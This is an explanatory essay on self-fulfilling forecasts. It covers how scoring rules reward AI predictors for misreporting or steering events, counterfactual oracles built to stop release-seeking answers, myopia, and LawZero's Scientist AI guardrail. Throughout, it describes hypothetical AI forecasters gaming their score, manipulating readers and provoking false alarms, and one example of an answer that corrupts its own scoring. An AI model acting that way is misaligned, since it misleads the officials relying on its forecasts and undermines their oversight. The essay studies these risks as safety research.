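- The *quadratic* score for a yes-or-no event is 1 − 2 × (error)², where the error is the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). A forecast of 90% earns 0.98 if the event happens and −0.62 if it does not. This is the squared error of the recession example, rescaled so that higher is better.
- The *logarithmic* score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 90% earns −0.105 if the event happens and −2.303 if it does not. As Oesterheld and colleagues note, developers train large language models on the same quantity with its sign reversed.

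A little algebra shows where the trouble starts. If the forecaster announces p and the true chance is q, the expected quadratic score is

1 − 2(p − q)² − 2q(1 − q).

The first subtraction is a penalty for inaccuracy. The second is a penalty for unpredictability, which is greatest when q is 50% and disappears when q is 0% or 100%. A weather forecaster cannot affect the second penalty, so they do best by announcing q, which avoids the first. But if q = f(p), the announcement affects both penalties, which is why a forecast of 0% scored best in the recession example.

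Another strictly proper rule would not remove this problem. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecast when the true chance is q. Oesterheld and colleagues rely on a theorem of the statisticians Gneiting and Raftery, which states that for every strictly proper rule G is strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards like a bowl. The expected score for announcing p when the truth is q is then

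S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where g is the slope of G. For a fixed p, this is a straight line that touches the bowl at p and lies below it everywhere else, so when q is fixed an honest forecast does best. However, a bowl cannot be flat. An honest forecaster must therefore earn more in some worlds than in others, and any rule that strictly rewards honesty has this side effect.

### Scoring the bank run

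The table applies both rules to the newspaper's bank-run formula. Three of the forecasts are self-consistent (10%, 60% and 90%), and the others are the best-scoring ones on either side.

| Newspaper prints | True chance of a run | Expected quadratic score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 | −0.316 |
| 5.5% | 8.6% | 0.841 | −0.301 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | −0.325 |
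| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | −0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 97% | 93.6% | 0.878 | −0.252 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 | Minus infinity |

Under both rules, the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected score. A newspaper that could publish only honest forecasts and cared only about its score would have no preference between a calm city and a ruined bank.

Without that limit, the newspaper would get its best expected score under the quadratic rule by announcing that a run is certain. The true chance of a run would then be 94.6%, and the newspaper would earn 1 point if it happened and lose 1 point if it didn't, for an expected score of 0.892. Compared with the honest forecast of 90%, it would lose 0.006 points by exaggerating but gain 0.078 because the outcome would be more predictable. The best forecast on the calm side is about 3%, which scores 0.844. The newspaper would therefore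 score higher by forecasting a run, even though this would lead to about 95 runs across a hundred such banks instead of about 8.

Certainty is too risky under the logarithmic rule, because a forecaster that gives zero probability to what then happens loses infinitely many points. The best forecast is about 97%, which still scores higher than the best calm forecast, about 5.5%.

Predicting a run scores higher because readers respond more strongly near 90% than near 10%, so exaggeration raises the score more at the high end. The bank's soundness and its depositors' losses affect the result only through f. If f had been steeper at the low end, predicting calm could have scored higher under the same rule.

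The newspaper's owner could also reverse the result by adding a bonus of 0.1 points whenever there is no run. The rule would still be strictly proper because the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, and a similar bonus for dry days wouldn't change what a weather forecaster announced. But here the bonus raises the expected score of the 3% forecast to about 0.936 and that of the 100% forecast to only about 0.897, so the newspaper now prints about 3%. A rule meant to measure accuracy now includes the owner's preference about banks, though the original rule also favoured an outcome without anyone having decided that it should.

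### Why misreporting usually pays

The result for the bank-run curve holds more generally. Suppose a forecaster starts from a self-consistent forecast and shifts it slightly. Under the quadratic rule, the penalty grows with the square of the error, so it is 0.0002 points for an error of one percentage point and 0.0008 for an error of two. The gain from moving the true chance grows roughly in proportion to how far it moves. A small enough shift in the right direction therefore gains more than it loses.

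In symbols, the expected score changes with the forecast at the rate

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p),

where a prime marks a slope. At a self-consistent forecast, f(p) = p, so the first term is zero. The second term is zero only if readers do not respond to small changes in the forecast there, or if the forecast happens to sit at the lowest point of the bowl.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a best-scoring forecast between 0% and 100% has zero probability of also being self-consistent. The theorem does not apply to a sunrise, where f is flat, and even where it applies, the misreport could be tiny.

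The garrison from the opening example is one of the coincidences. Its chance of attack is f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, so the self-consistent forecast is 50%. That is the bottom of the bowl for both rules, so the honest forecast gets the best score. Even without such a coincidence, a forecaster gains little by misreporting when the reader works against the forecast, as in the tax-cut example.

Misreporting can matter much more when readers tend to fulfil a forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any strictly proper rule and any self-consistent forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, there is a reaction function under which that forecast is the only self-consistent one and yet another forecast scores higher. They construct a world in which forecasts almost fulfil themselves, but not quite. For example, suppose that negotiators work hard for a ceasefire only if they think it likely, so that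 its true chance is

f(p) = 0.04 + 0.9p.

The only self-consistent forecast of a ceasefire is 40%, which has an expected quadratic score of 0.52. A forecast of 0% makes the true chance 4% and has an expected score of 0.92, the highest possible. An auditor would find the 0% forecast only four points from the truth, although it makes the chance of a ceasefire 36 points lower than it would be under the 40% forecast.

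Oesterheld and colleagues also calculate a limit on how inaccurate the best-scoring forecast can be. If a one-point change in the forecast never moves the true chance by more than s points, the best-scoring forecast is at most 50s percentage points from the truth under the quadratic rule and about 22s under the logarithmic rule. In the recession example s is 0.5, so the limits are 25 and 11 points. The quadratic rule leads to a forecast of 0%, which is 20 points from the truth. The logarithmic rule leads to a forecast of about 18% and a true chance of about 29%, so the error is close to its limit. Using the logarithmic rule, as language-model developers already do, would roughly halve the error here, but the finance ministry would still get a forecast well below the true chance.

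If s is below 1, dividing each limit by 1 − s gives the greatest possible distance from the self-consistent forecast. As s approaches 1, this distance becomes too large to be useful. For the ceasefire, where s is 0.9, the quadratic limit becomes 450 percentage points, which rules out no forecast.

### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

For yes-or-no events, a designer can make the misreport as small as desired. The error depends on the slope of the bowl divided by its curvature, so the designer can choose a bowl that keeps this ratio small everywhere. For the exponential curve G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, the ratio is 1/K at every point, and the best-scoring forecast is at most s/K from the truth.

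However, this makes the stakes extremely uneven. To keep the error within one percentage point when s is 0.5, K must be 50. The rule then penalizes a small mistake about 4,000 times as heavily when the true probability is near 67% as when it is near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. They expect that a model trained with such a rule might forecast badly wherever the stakes are low. They also prove that every rule with a comparable guarantee has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

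Even then, the repair only corrects misreporting. The exponential curve rises from 0% to 100%, so among several honest forecasts the highest scores best. With a large K, the newspaper would print almost exactly 90%, and the run would usually follow. Under a mirror-image rule, 10% would score best. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a self-consistent forecast between two others never scores best under a strictly proper rule, so no such rule would lead the newspaper to choose 60% from its three honest answers.

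With more than two outcomes, even the misreporting cannot be fully fixed. Suppose a ministry asks for the probabilities of recession, stagnation and growth. A forecast is now a point in a triangle, and the bowl is a surface above it. Honest forecasts on the same contour line of that surface get the same score. A forecaster that misreports along a contour line loses very little. If readers respond by shifting the true probabilities uphill, towards values where honest forecasts score higher, the misreport raises the forecaster's score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule has this problem under some reaction function, however weakly readers respond.

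This theorem rules out a perfect repair but gives little information about how large the errors must be. When responses are weak, the error it proves unavoidable is only about 1.3% of s. If a one-point change in the forecast moves the truth by a tenth of a point, this error is about a tenth of a percentage point.

Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations to better estimate how large the errors are likely to be. For yes-or-no events, they used straight-line reaction functions with slopes from 0 to 1. The worst errors matched the theoretical limits for slopes up to 0.5. They shrank at steeper slopes because readers' reactions make almost any forecast come true when the slope is close to 1.

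For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random reaction functions and searched for the forecast that scored best under the quadratic rule for each. The search finished within the time limit for 948 of them. The average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, roughly the result of overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. The distance was at least 0.138 in a quarter of the runs and at most 0.042 in another quarter. Errors tended to be larger when the self-consistent forecast was lopsided, and this mattered somewhat more than how strongly readers responded.

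Errors above 5 to 10% were common in these simulations. But the reaction functions were randomly generated, so a finance ministry cannot use the results to estimate how large its own adviser's errors would be.

### Choosing, misreporting and shaping the future

The Predict-O-Matic worry combines three claims that need separate support. A forecaster might choose among several self-consistent forecasts, it might announce a false number to raise its score, and it might change the world so that later questions are easier to forecast.

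A forecaster can choose among self-consistent forecasts without saying anything false and, as the newspaper example showed, without leaving any sign of the choice in its record. By telling a central bank 90% when 10% would also have been true, an adviser could decide whether depositors lost their savings without giving an order. Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that the real difficulty is the forecaster's ability to pick among many answers that would each hold once announced. Influence alone is not a fault, because people consult a forecaster in order to be influenced by it.

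Such a choice could decide an election. A paper on polling quoted in the same collection of real-life examples proves that a pollster can always find at least one prediction that will come true without changing the winner. But there may be others that would also come true and would change the winner. A pollster who published one of those could cite the result as proof of accuracy.

This power exists only where readers react to a forecast strongly enough that several different forecasts would each be honest. Misreporting requires a much weaker reaction, as the ceasefire example shows, but it leaves evidence. If a newspaper declares a hundred bank runs certain and about five never happen, an auditor will notice. An auditor of war forecasts could miss the same kind of misreporting because there may be only one or two cases to check.

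A reward for accuracy can also discourage useful warnings. In the summer of 2014, a widely noticed forecast projected up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015. It was a gross overestimate, but people later credited it as a "call to arms" that helped trigger the international response. The forecast assumed no further intervention, so a crude scoring system that compared it with the actual number of cases would penalize it unfairly.

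In the garrison example, the adviser's best expected score is 0.5 if the commander reads the warning and responds. If the adviser could get the commander to ignore an accurate forecast of an 80% chance of attack, perhaps by burying it in a long report, its expected score would rise to 0.68. The garrison would then face an 80% chance of attack instead of 50%.

The claim that a forecaster will influence events now to make its later forecasts easier also assumes that the forecaster gives weight to its future scores. Suppose a finance ministry asks every year whether its currency will move by more than 5%. While the currency floats, the chance is 50%, and an honest forecast scores 0.5. If the government fixed the exchange rate, the chance would fall to 5% and an honest forecast would score 0.905. A false alarm that frightened the ministry into fixing the rate would lower the forecaster's score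 by at most 1.5 points this year and raise it by about 0.4 points in each later year, which would make up for the loss within four years. A forecaster that gives weight only to its score on the current question would have no reason to raise the alarm.

The theorems of Oesterheld and colleagues concern a single forecast, so they do not establish this claim. Permanent surnames are a loose historical parallel. States introduced them partly to identify people for taxation and conscription, often against local resistance. This made society easier to predict, but officials did it for revenue and soldiers, and they had the power to impose the change directly.

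A reward for accuracy can also favour disruption. In a prediction market, traders profit by being right when others are wrong, so a trader who can cause an unlikely event has a reason to bet on it first. The Predict-O-Matic story gives assassination as an example. In a milder case, a supposed polling firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of Michigan's sitting senator, Debbie Stabenow. The price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. Market users may have faked the poll, and a political scientist who investigated it thought they mainly wanted to fool the press. After the poll appeared, Kid Rock said he would take a "hard look" at running.

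Oesterheld and colleagues find that market prices should be close to self-consistent if each trader has little influence on the price. Their model does not cover a trader who acts outside the market to change the event.

### Would training produce such a forecaster?

This mathematics describes what a forecaster would announce if it maximised its expected score, but rewarding accuracy does not necessarily produce such a forecaster. Ordinary training uses historical records, and a model's predictions about the bank failures of 1932 cannot change what happened. Training therefore never rewards the model for influencing an outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that such a model may not learn to take its own influence into account. It might instead match its forecast to its picture of the world and so settle at a self-consistent forecast, much as a model trained with a stop-gradient does.

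Armstrong also thinks that a simple predictor would probably never find an extreme self-confirming answer. He illustrates the importance of search with a small simulation. A program predicts a number between −5 and 5, and any answer in a narrow range around 2.5 corrupts the scoring and earns a perfect result. A program that could try only the eleven whole numbers never found this range, but one that could try 101 values, spaced a tenth apart, found an answer in it and gave that answer from then on.

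He fears that a real system would learn gradually. Even routine forecasts change readers' behaviour a little, so a system that learns from the results may discover which answers tend to come true and become better at manipulating people. A sufficiently capable system might also work out from its general knowledge that some answers fulfil themselves, even if it never saw this happen in training. The experiments on learned steering discussed later give direct evidence on whether training makes a system use such knowledge to raise its score.

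## The view that a predictor should ignore its own influence

One way to stop a forecaster from making the world easier to predict is to score or train it so that it never gains by influencing the reader. AI-safety researchers have proposed two main methods. The first scores only the answers that nobody reads. The second trains the forecaster on a fixed record of the past and gives it no feedback from the forecasts it releases.

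### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the *counterfactual oracle*, a predictor scored only on occasions when nobody reads its answer. They wanted the design to stay safe even if the system were far more intelligent than its users, so they assumed that at least one possible answer would lead to its release from human control, and that being released would bring it the highest possible reward.

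1. The users ask about something that a machine can check later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle produces an answer.
3. A random event, which the answer cannot affect, occasionally erases the answer before anyone sees it.
4. If the answer survives, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do the users read the answer.
5. If the random event erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule.

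Suppose the probability of erasure is 1%, and let q₀ be the chance of the event when nobody has read a forecast. Under the quadratic rule, the expected reward for answering p is

0.01 × [1 − 2(p − q₀)² − 2q₀(1 − q₀)].

The brackets contain the same penalties for inaccuracy and unpredictability as before. But the true chance is now q₀, which the answer cannot change, so the oracle cannot change the unpredictability penalty and does best by answering q₀. An answer that frightened depositors or persuaded an official to release the system would take effect only after the oracle had shut down with a reward of zero.

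The main drawback is slow learning. At a 1% rate, only about 10 answers in 1,000 are scored. A ministry that asked one question a week would wait almost two years, on average, for each scored answer. Ten results are also a poor test of accuracy. If an oracle correctly gave every event a 40% chance, the share that happened would typically differ from 40% by about 15 percentage points in ten scored cases and 1.5 points in a thousand.

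Each erasure also deprives someone of a warning. The garrison in the opening example faced an 80% chance of attack without a warning and a 32% chance after a forecast of 80%. If a thousand such garrisons consulted the oracle, about ten would get no warning, and there would be about five more attacks than if all had been warned. A higher erasure rate would speed up learning but proportionally increase the number of additional attacks.

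Another drawback is that some questions require people to act even when the answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone still tests the treatment after an erasure. Similarly, a ministry that asked whether a reform would succeed would sometimes have to carry out the reform without seeing the answer.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", the imagined world the system uses to work out its answer. Users would then receive every warning, but there would be no real unread answers to check, so accuracy would depend on how well the system modelled what people would have done without the forecast.

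Armstrong and O'Rourke also tested their original design in a small simulation. They trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the prediction. When investors and consumers did see it, a company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the published prediction was 6.

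The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. More training could not have helped, because the network had already learned exactly what its scoring rewarded. The same formula gives a self-consistent forecast of 10.5 for that company.

### A forecast about a world the reader has left

Suppose the bank in the newspaper example has a 40% chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing. A counterfactual oracle forecasts 40%. Once the newspaper prints this number, the bank-run formula gives a true chance of 35.5%, so the forecast is 4.5 percentage points too high.

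Accepting this error gives the newspaper a single answer, so nobody has to choose among three. The answer is also less sensitive to small mistakes in the no-forecast estimate. Under the earlier rule, which starts from that estimate and corrects it until the forecast holds, estimates of 59% and 61% led to forecasts of 10% and 90%. A counterfactual oracle would print 59% or 61%, and the true chance of a run would become 58.8% or 61.2%.

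But because the oracle doesn't consider outcomes, it also misses good ones. A forecast of 40% leads to about 35 runs across a hundred such banks, whereas a forecast of 10% would lead to only ten and so be exactly right. Defenders of the view accept this drawback because they don't want the forecaster to decide which outcome is better.

Heitzig objects to the counterfactual question, which is how likely an event would be if the reader never learned the answer. The reader knows when asking that they will learn the answer, which makes that assumption false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes a situation the reader was never going to be in.

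One reply is that people often need to know what will happen if they do nothing. A garrison commander who hears "80% if nobody warns you" has good reason to put soldiers on the walls, even though this makes the number wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* argues that when people ask an oracle to identify risks, they want predictions that become self-negating. The 2014 Ebola projection was useful in this way.

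This reply depends on the forecast being clearly labelled. A commander who took 80% as the chance of attack after the warning would overestimate it by 48 points. The reply also works best when the two worlds differ because of the reader's own response, since the reader can then allow for it. A finance minister who publishes the 40% forecast for the bank cannot easily work out how depositors will respond. The minister needs the 35.5% figure to decide how much emergency cash to hold.

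Armstrong and O'Rourke describe questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it, so the difference between the two worlds is harmless. In their simulation, the most profitable company earns 25 if nobody reads the prediction and 32.5 if people do, and it ranks first either way. A regulator could likewise use a counterfactual oracle to decide which of five banks to inspect first, provided that the announcement did not change which bank was weakest.

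Heitzig is right that 40% is the wrong forecast of what will happen to the bank. It is still the right estimate of the danger if the ministry receives no forecast, which is enough for some decisions. But what it means to receive no forecast may become less clear as a government comes to depend on its adviser. If the ministry asks every week, erasing an answer puts officials in the unusual position of expecting advice and receiving none. They might become more cautious or ask someone else.

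### Counterfactual and consequence-blind predictors

A predictor may forecast what would happen if nobody read its answer, yet still choose that answer for its effect on the real world. Rubi and Johannes, in a post on the Alignment Forum, therefore distinguish counterfactual predictors from *consequence-blind* ones. A counterfactual predictor forecasts a world that it does not influence, while a predictor is consequence-blind if the effects of an answer play no part in how it chooses that answer.

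They illustrate the difference with someone whose friends ask whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may choose the answer that most impresses their friends. The table shows what each type of predictor might forecast in the bank-run example if the chance of a run is 40% when no forecast is published.

| | Consequence-blind | Takes consequences into account |
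|---|---|---|
| **Counterfactual:** forecasts a world where nobody reads the answer | 40% | Any number that serves its purpose in the real world |
| **Factual:** forecasts the world as it will actually be | Possibly 10%, if it keeps correcting from 40% | 100%, the best-scoring forecast under the quadratic rule |

A factual predictor can have an accurate picture of the world, including the computer it runs on, and still be consequence-blind if it does not connect that computer with the answer it is choosing. It may still reach a self-consistent forecast by predicting what a copy of itself would say, which requires predicting what another copy would say, and so on. Rubi and Johannes find this worrying because nobody knows which forecast it would reach, but they think it is probably safer than a predictor that chooses among self-consistent forecasts to achieve a goal. They think a counterfactual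 oracle is safer than a factual one only to the extent that it is also consequence-blind.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's design also requires the predictor to be *myopic*, Rubi and Johannes's term for a predictor that chooses each answer only for how well that answer will score, without counting later rewards. Erasure alone does not make a predictor myopic.

In the earlier currency example, a false alarm frightened the ministry into fixing the exchange rate, and within four years the predictor had regained the score it lost. If a random event erases 1% of the answers and only those are scored, the expected loss and gain both become about a hundred times smaller, so the predictor regains the loss just as quickly. An answer that people read today can still make later scored questions easier.

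Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that many training methods produce myopic predictors by default. They think myopia is probably necessary for safety, but they know of no way to make it more likely.

### When answers leak and other forecasters respond

Even a myopic oracle can learn from outcomes its answers may have influenced if its hidden answers become public in another form. Rubi and Johannes expect that users who really want an answer will ask the same question again, perhaps in different words. Suppose a ministry asks about a bank ten times and each answer has an independent 1% chance of erasure. If one answer is erased, the chance that the other nine were also erased is one in a billion billion. The oracle's score is therefore almost always based on what happens after the ministry has read its opinion of the bank.

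The ministry could prevent this by erasing all ten answers together, which Armstrong and O'Rourke's design allows. But the ministry would have to know which questions were related, because an answer about deposits, a merger or next month's interest rates might reveal just as much about the bank.

A second oracle causes a similar problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if users respond to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question, the first may predict this and therefore forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes extend this to rival developers whose oracles both forecast semiconductor prices, each on the assumption that its own answer is hidden but the other's is public.

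Two oracles that each ignore their own influence can still arrive together at a self-consistent forecast. Suppose two newspapers each use a counterfactual oracle, and depositors who see only one forecast react to that one. Each oracle predicts what would happen if its own forecast were hidden, so its best answer is the bank-run formula f applied to the other's forecast. The forecasts are stable only if both are 10%, both are 60% or both are 90%. If the oracles start at 40% and take turns responding to each other, they move to 35.5%, then 30.4%, and eventually to 10%.

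This could easily happen in government, where a central bank, a finance ministry and several private lenders might all ask their own systems about the same bank. Rubi and Johannes conclude that a reliable solution would require each oracle to forecast a world in which oracles do not and cannot exist. Nobody knows how to train for that, since there are no real cases from such a world. That world would also be so unlike ours that forecasts about it might be of little use.

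They also suggest a compromise, in which the oracle assumes that a simple stand-in has answered in its place. If the stand-in always says 50%, the bank-run formula gives 47.6%. This avoids an endless exchange between forecasters and describes a world much like the real one. But the oracle would answer 10% if the stand-in said 10%, and 90% if the stand-in said 90%, so whoever designed the stand-in could decide whether the bank fails.

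### LawZero's Scientist AI

The non-profit research organisation LawZero takes a different approach. Its proposed *Scientist AI* would predict the effects of its own forecasts but have no stake in them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, divide the work as follows:

- The *Predictor* gives a probability for any statement that is either true or false. Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the set of probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from broad initial beliefs and updating them on a fixed body of data.
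- The *Scaffold* is ordinary program code that consults the Predictor and decides what to release. People can inspect and audit its rules.
- The *Guardrail* uses a Predictor to estimate whether releasing an answer would cause harm. If the estimated increase in risk is too large, the system gives no prediction.

Before training, another part of the system labels the data by source. A web page claiming that a bank is insolvent becomes a record that someone made this claim, and the Predictor must estimate separately whether the bank is insolvent. This labeling is meant to stop the Predictor from imitating the goals and deceptions of the people who wrote its training data.

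The central requirement is *consequence-invariant training*, in which the effects of releasing predictions never influence which predictor training selects. Developers may train the Predictor to estimate what a forecast would cause, but they may not reward it for causing anything. They also may not choose between versions according to how well their forecasts turned out after release. Outcomes observed after release may enter the training data only as ordinary records for a new training run.

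Governments might find this rule hard to follow. A ministry with two versions of a forecasting system would naturally keep the one with the better record. But if the forecasts had affected events, the ministry might be selecting the version that made events easier to predict, even though no engineer intended this.

Bengio and colleagues also define the requirement mathematically. They consider swaps of future outcomes that leave the past unchanged and preserve the initial probabilities. Training is consequence-invariant if it proceeds the same way when such a swap is applied throughout. A training process that favoured one of two equally likely futures would fail the test, because swapping the futures would reverse its preference.

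They illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore self-consistent, and a predictor could drive the marker towards +5 by favouring steps to the right when the marker is below +5 and steps to the left when it is above. Invariance prevents this because any pull towards +5 would require an equal pull towards −5. However, it would not prevent a predictor from steering towards zero, because swapping left and right leaves zero in the same place.

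The bank run lacks this symmetry because a run with a 40% chance and a calm day with a 60% chance are not simply interchangeable. The mathematical condition therefore gives less direct protection in this case. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is strong and hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

### How the Scientist AI handles its own influence

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a released prediction may change the event and so make itself wrong. They reply that the Predictor should treat each release as an *intervention*, an action that sets the published number from outside. If a newspaper prints a 90% chance that a bank will fail, the Predictor should estimate only how people will respond to that number, without taking it as evidence that the bank was already weak.

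The Predictor is thus estimating the reaction function. In the bank-run example, it would report a 40% chance of a run if the newspaper printed nothing, 35.5% if it printed 40%, and 90% if it printed 90%. These are answers to different questions, so the Predictor has nothing to choose between. The Scaffold then looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(run | newspaper prints q),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate and "prints" means an intervention. This is the condition f(p) = p again. If several numbers satisfy it, the Scaffold applies a rule that people have written down and can audit, and if none does, it can release the number that comes closest.

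Heitzig's objection does not apply to this design, because the design describes the world after the reader has seen the answer. Heitzig reads the question the same way and notes that the problem of multiple answers moves from the Predictor to the Scaffold.

The Guardrail may rule out some of those answers. It measures risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that an event happens to the chance that it doesn't. Suppose the designers name a bank run as the harm to avoid and limit the increase to 0.5. Compared with publishing nothing, a forecast of 60% raises the log-odds of a run by about 0.8 and a forecast of 90% by about 2.6, so the Guardrail blocks both. A forecast of 10% lowers the log-odds, so the system can release it.

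The system would then favour the calm outcome because people had openly told it to. Bengio and colleagues consider the choice of harm a difficult question for human judgement and do not try to settle it.

The design also relies on silence being the cautious option, but without a warning the garrison faces an 80% chance of attack. Silence could also alarm depositors if they learned that the system had refused to answer a question about their bank.

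### What the safety bound assumes

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it with the Guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above an acceptable limit, compared with never answering. They prove that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The definition of R groups possible Predictors by training loss, which measures how far each one is from its target. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the greatest factor by which training could increase the share in a group. If at most one Predictor in a million in each group were dangerous before training, and training increased that share no more than a thousandfold, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a thousand.

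The proof is short. At any stage of training, the share of dangerous Predictors in each group is at most C × R, so the average across all groups cannot exceed C × R. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one group, but failing to find them would not prove it.

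The argument that R is small relies on harms that require many coordinated errors. For example, a mental-health chatbot could gradually harm a hundred users over a hundred safety-critical messages each only if the Guardrail made 10,000 mistakes in the same direction. If each mistake independently had a 1% chance, the probability of all of them would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence.

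A single mistake may be enough to cause a bank run. If the Guardrail badly underestimated the effect of a 90% forecast, the system could release it and depositors could respond by withdrawing their money. The paper's argument covers only harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause unless the mistake is very large. For bank runs, or first strikes prompted by a forecast, safety would depend much more on the Predictor's accuracy than on the rarity of dangerous Predictors.

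Approving each release separately may also not be enough. With a limit of 0.5, the Guardrail would allow three successive forecasts that each raised the log-odds of a run by 0.4. Together they could raise the chance of a run from 40% to about 69%. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume that even an ideal Predictor's releases would keep the total risk within the acceptable limit, and say that developers must check this for each use.

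The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or data that someone has selected to steer the result. It applies to a single Predictor, so the paper leaves open whether the theorem's guarantees would hold when several interact, as the two newspapers' oracles did. The paper sets out requirements for a system but reports no test of a working one.

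### Self-fulfilling answers outside the training data

Rubi and Johannes point out that training on historical records cannot determine what a predictor will do once its answers influence events. A predictor that forecasts the real world and one that forecasts a world without its answer would get identical scores throughout training. The scores therefore would not show whether a system that knew about self-fulfilling forecasts would use that knowledge when choosing an answer.

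Erasing some answers before anyone reads them gives a clearer signal, because a predictor that forecast the world after publication would score badly on those answers. But answers that people read score zero whatever their content. If the predictor could tell in advance which answers would be read, it could give any answer in those cases and be accurate only when the answer would be erased. The predictor, like its users, must therefore be unable to tell in advance which answers will be erased.

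To address the gap, *The Scientist AI*, a plain-language overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), proposes asking the estimator during training how likely an event would be if it gave a particular answer, and repeating this for different answers. It says that evaluating such hypothetical cases accurately remains an open problem. After a newspaper prints a forecast of 10%, people can see what depositors do, but not what they would have done after reading 90%.

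Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes. They also assume that the causes of future events have already operated in the past, so the Predictor can learn about them from old data. That assumption is reasonable for the laws of physics but less certain for a government's response to a forecasting system that it trusts more than any previous adviser, since the records may contain no comparable case.

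An honest Predictor could then be wrong about its own influence. If it had learned that garrisons ignore warnings, it would predict an 80% chance of attack whatever number the system released. That would make 80% appear self-consistent, so the Scaffold would release it, and the true chance would then fall to 32%. The commander would have received the same number that a counterfactual oracle gives, but would mistake it for the chance of attack after the warning.

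## The view that forecasts should be tied to the reader's possible actions

A government can also ask how likely war is if it imposes sanctions and how likely if it does not, rather than just how likely war is. Each answer is a *conditional forecast*, a forecast of the outcome given a named action by the reader. Climate scientists already make conditional forecasts when they project temperatures under different emissions scenarios. The garrison's 80% forecast became wrong as soon as the commander acted on it, but a forecast of "80% if you do nothing" would have stayed true whatever the commander did.

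This approach suits decisions in which a government has only a few options. For example, an AI system might tell a finance ministry that the chance of a bank run is 40% if the ministry doesn't guarantee the bank's deposits and 3% if it does. Both forecasts can be correct, and the ministry can compare them to see what the guarantee would achieve. A counterfactual oracle would forecast only what would happen if the ministry received no forecast, and a self-consistent forecaster would have to guess what the ministry was going to do.

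### When a conditional forecast stays correct

Boeken's 2026 talk, *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, describes a case like the famine trigger, in which any single forecast becomes wrong once announced. An event has an 80% chance if the authorities do nothing and a 25% chance if they intervene, and they intervene whenever the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast that gives both probabilities, 80% without intervention and 25% with it, is correct whichever they choose.

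In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij prove when this method is reliable. If we know only which variables can influence which others, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the forecast affects the outcome entirely through the named actions. Each action then has exactly one correct forecast, so the adviser cannot choose among several honest answers. If every action also keeps some chance of being taken and data are plentiful, one round of retraining produces the correct forecasts, and later rounds do not change them.

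The question also has to be about what the action would cause. Suppose half of all crises are severe, and only the ministry knows which, from secret intelligence. Without sanctions, the chance of peace is 80% in a mild crisis and 20% in a severe one, and sanctions add ten percentage points in either. If the ministry imposes sanctions only in severe crises, peace will follow in 30% of the cases with sanctions and 80% of those without. An adviser that learned from records of these cases would predict a much lower chance of peace with sanctions than without. If the ministry believed sanctions caused the difference and stopped imposing them, the chance of peace in severe crises would fall from 30% to 20%. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij exclude this problem by assuming that nothing hidden influences both the action and the outcome, which is a strong assumption when governments act on secret intelligence.

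### Why an adviser might hide the better action

Even when correct conditional forecasts exist, a reward for accuracy may not produce them. Suppose a government in a crisis can take action A, which has a 70% chance of leading to peace, or action B, which has a 5% chance. It takes whichever action its adviser forecasts is more likely to lead to peace, and then scores the adviser under the quadratic rule. The government can score only the forecast for the action it took, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other.

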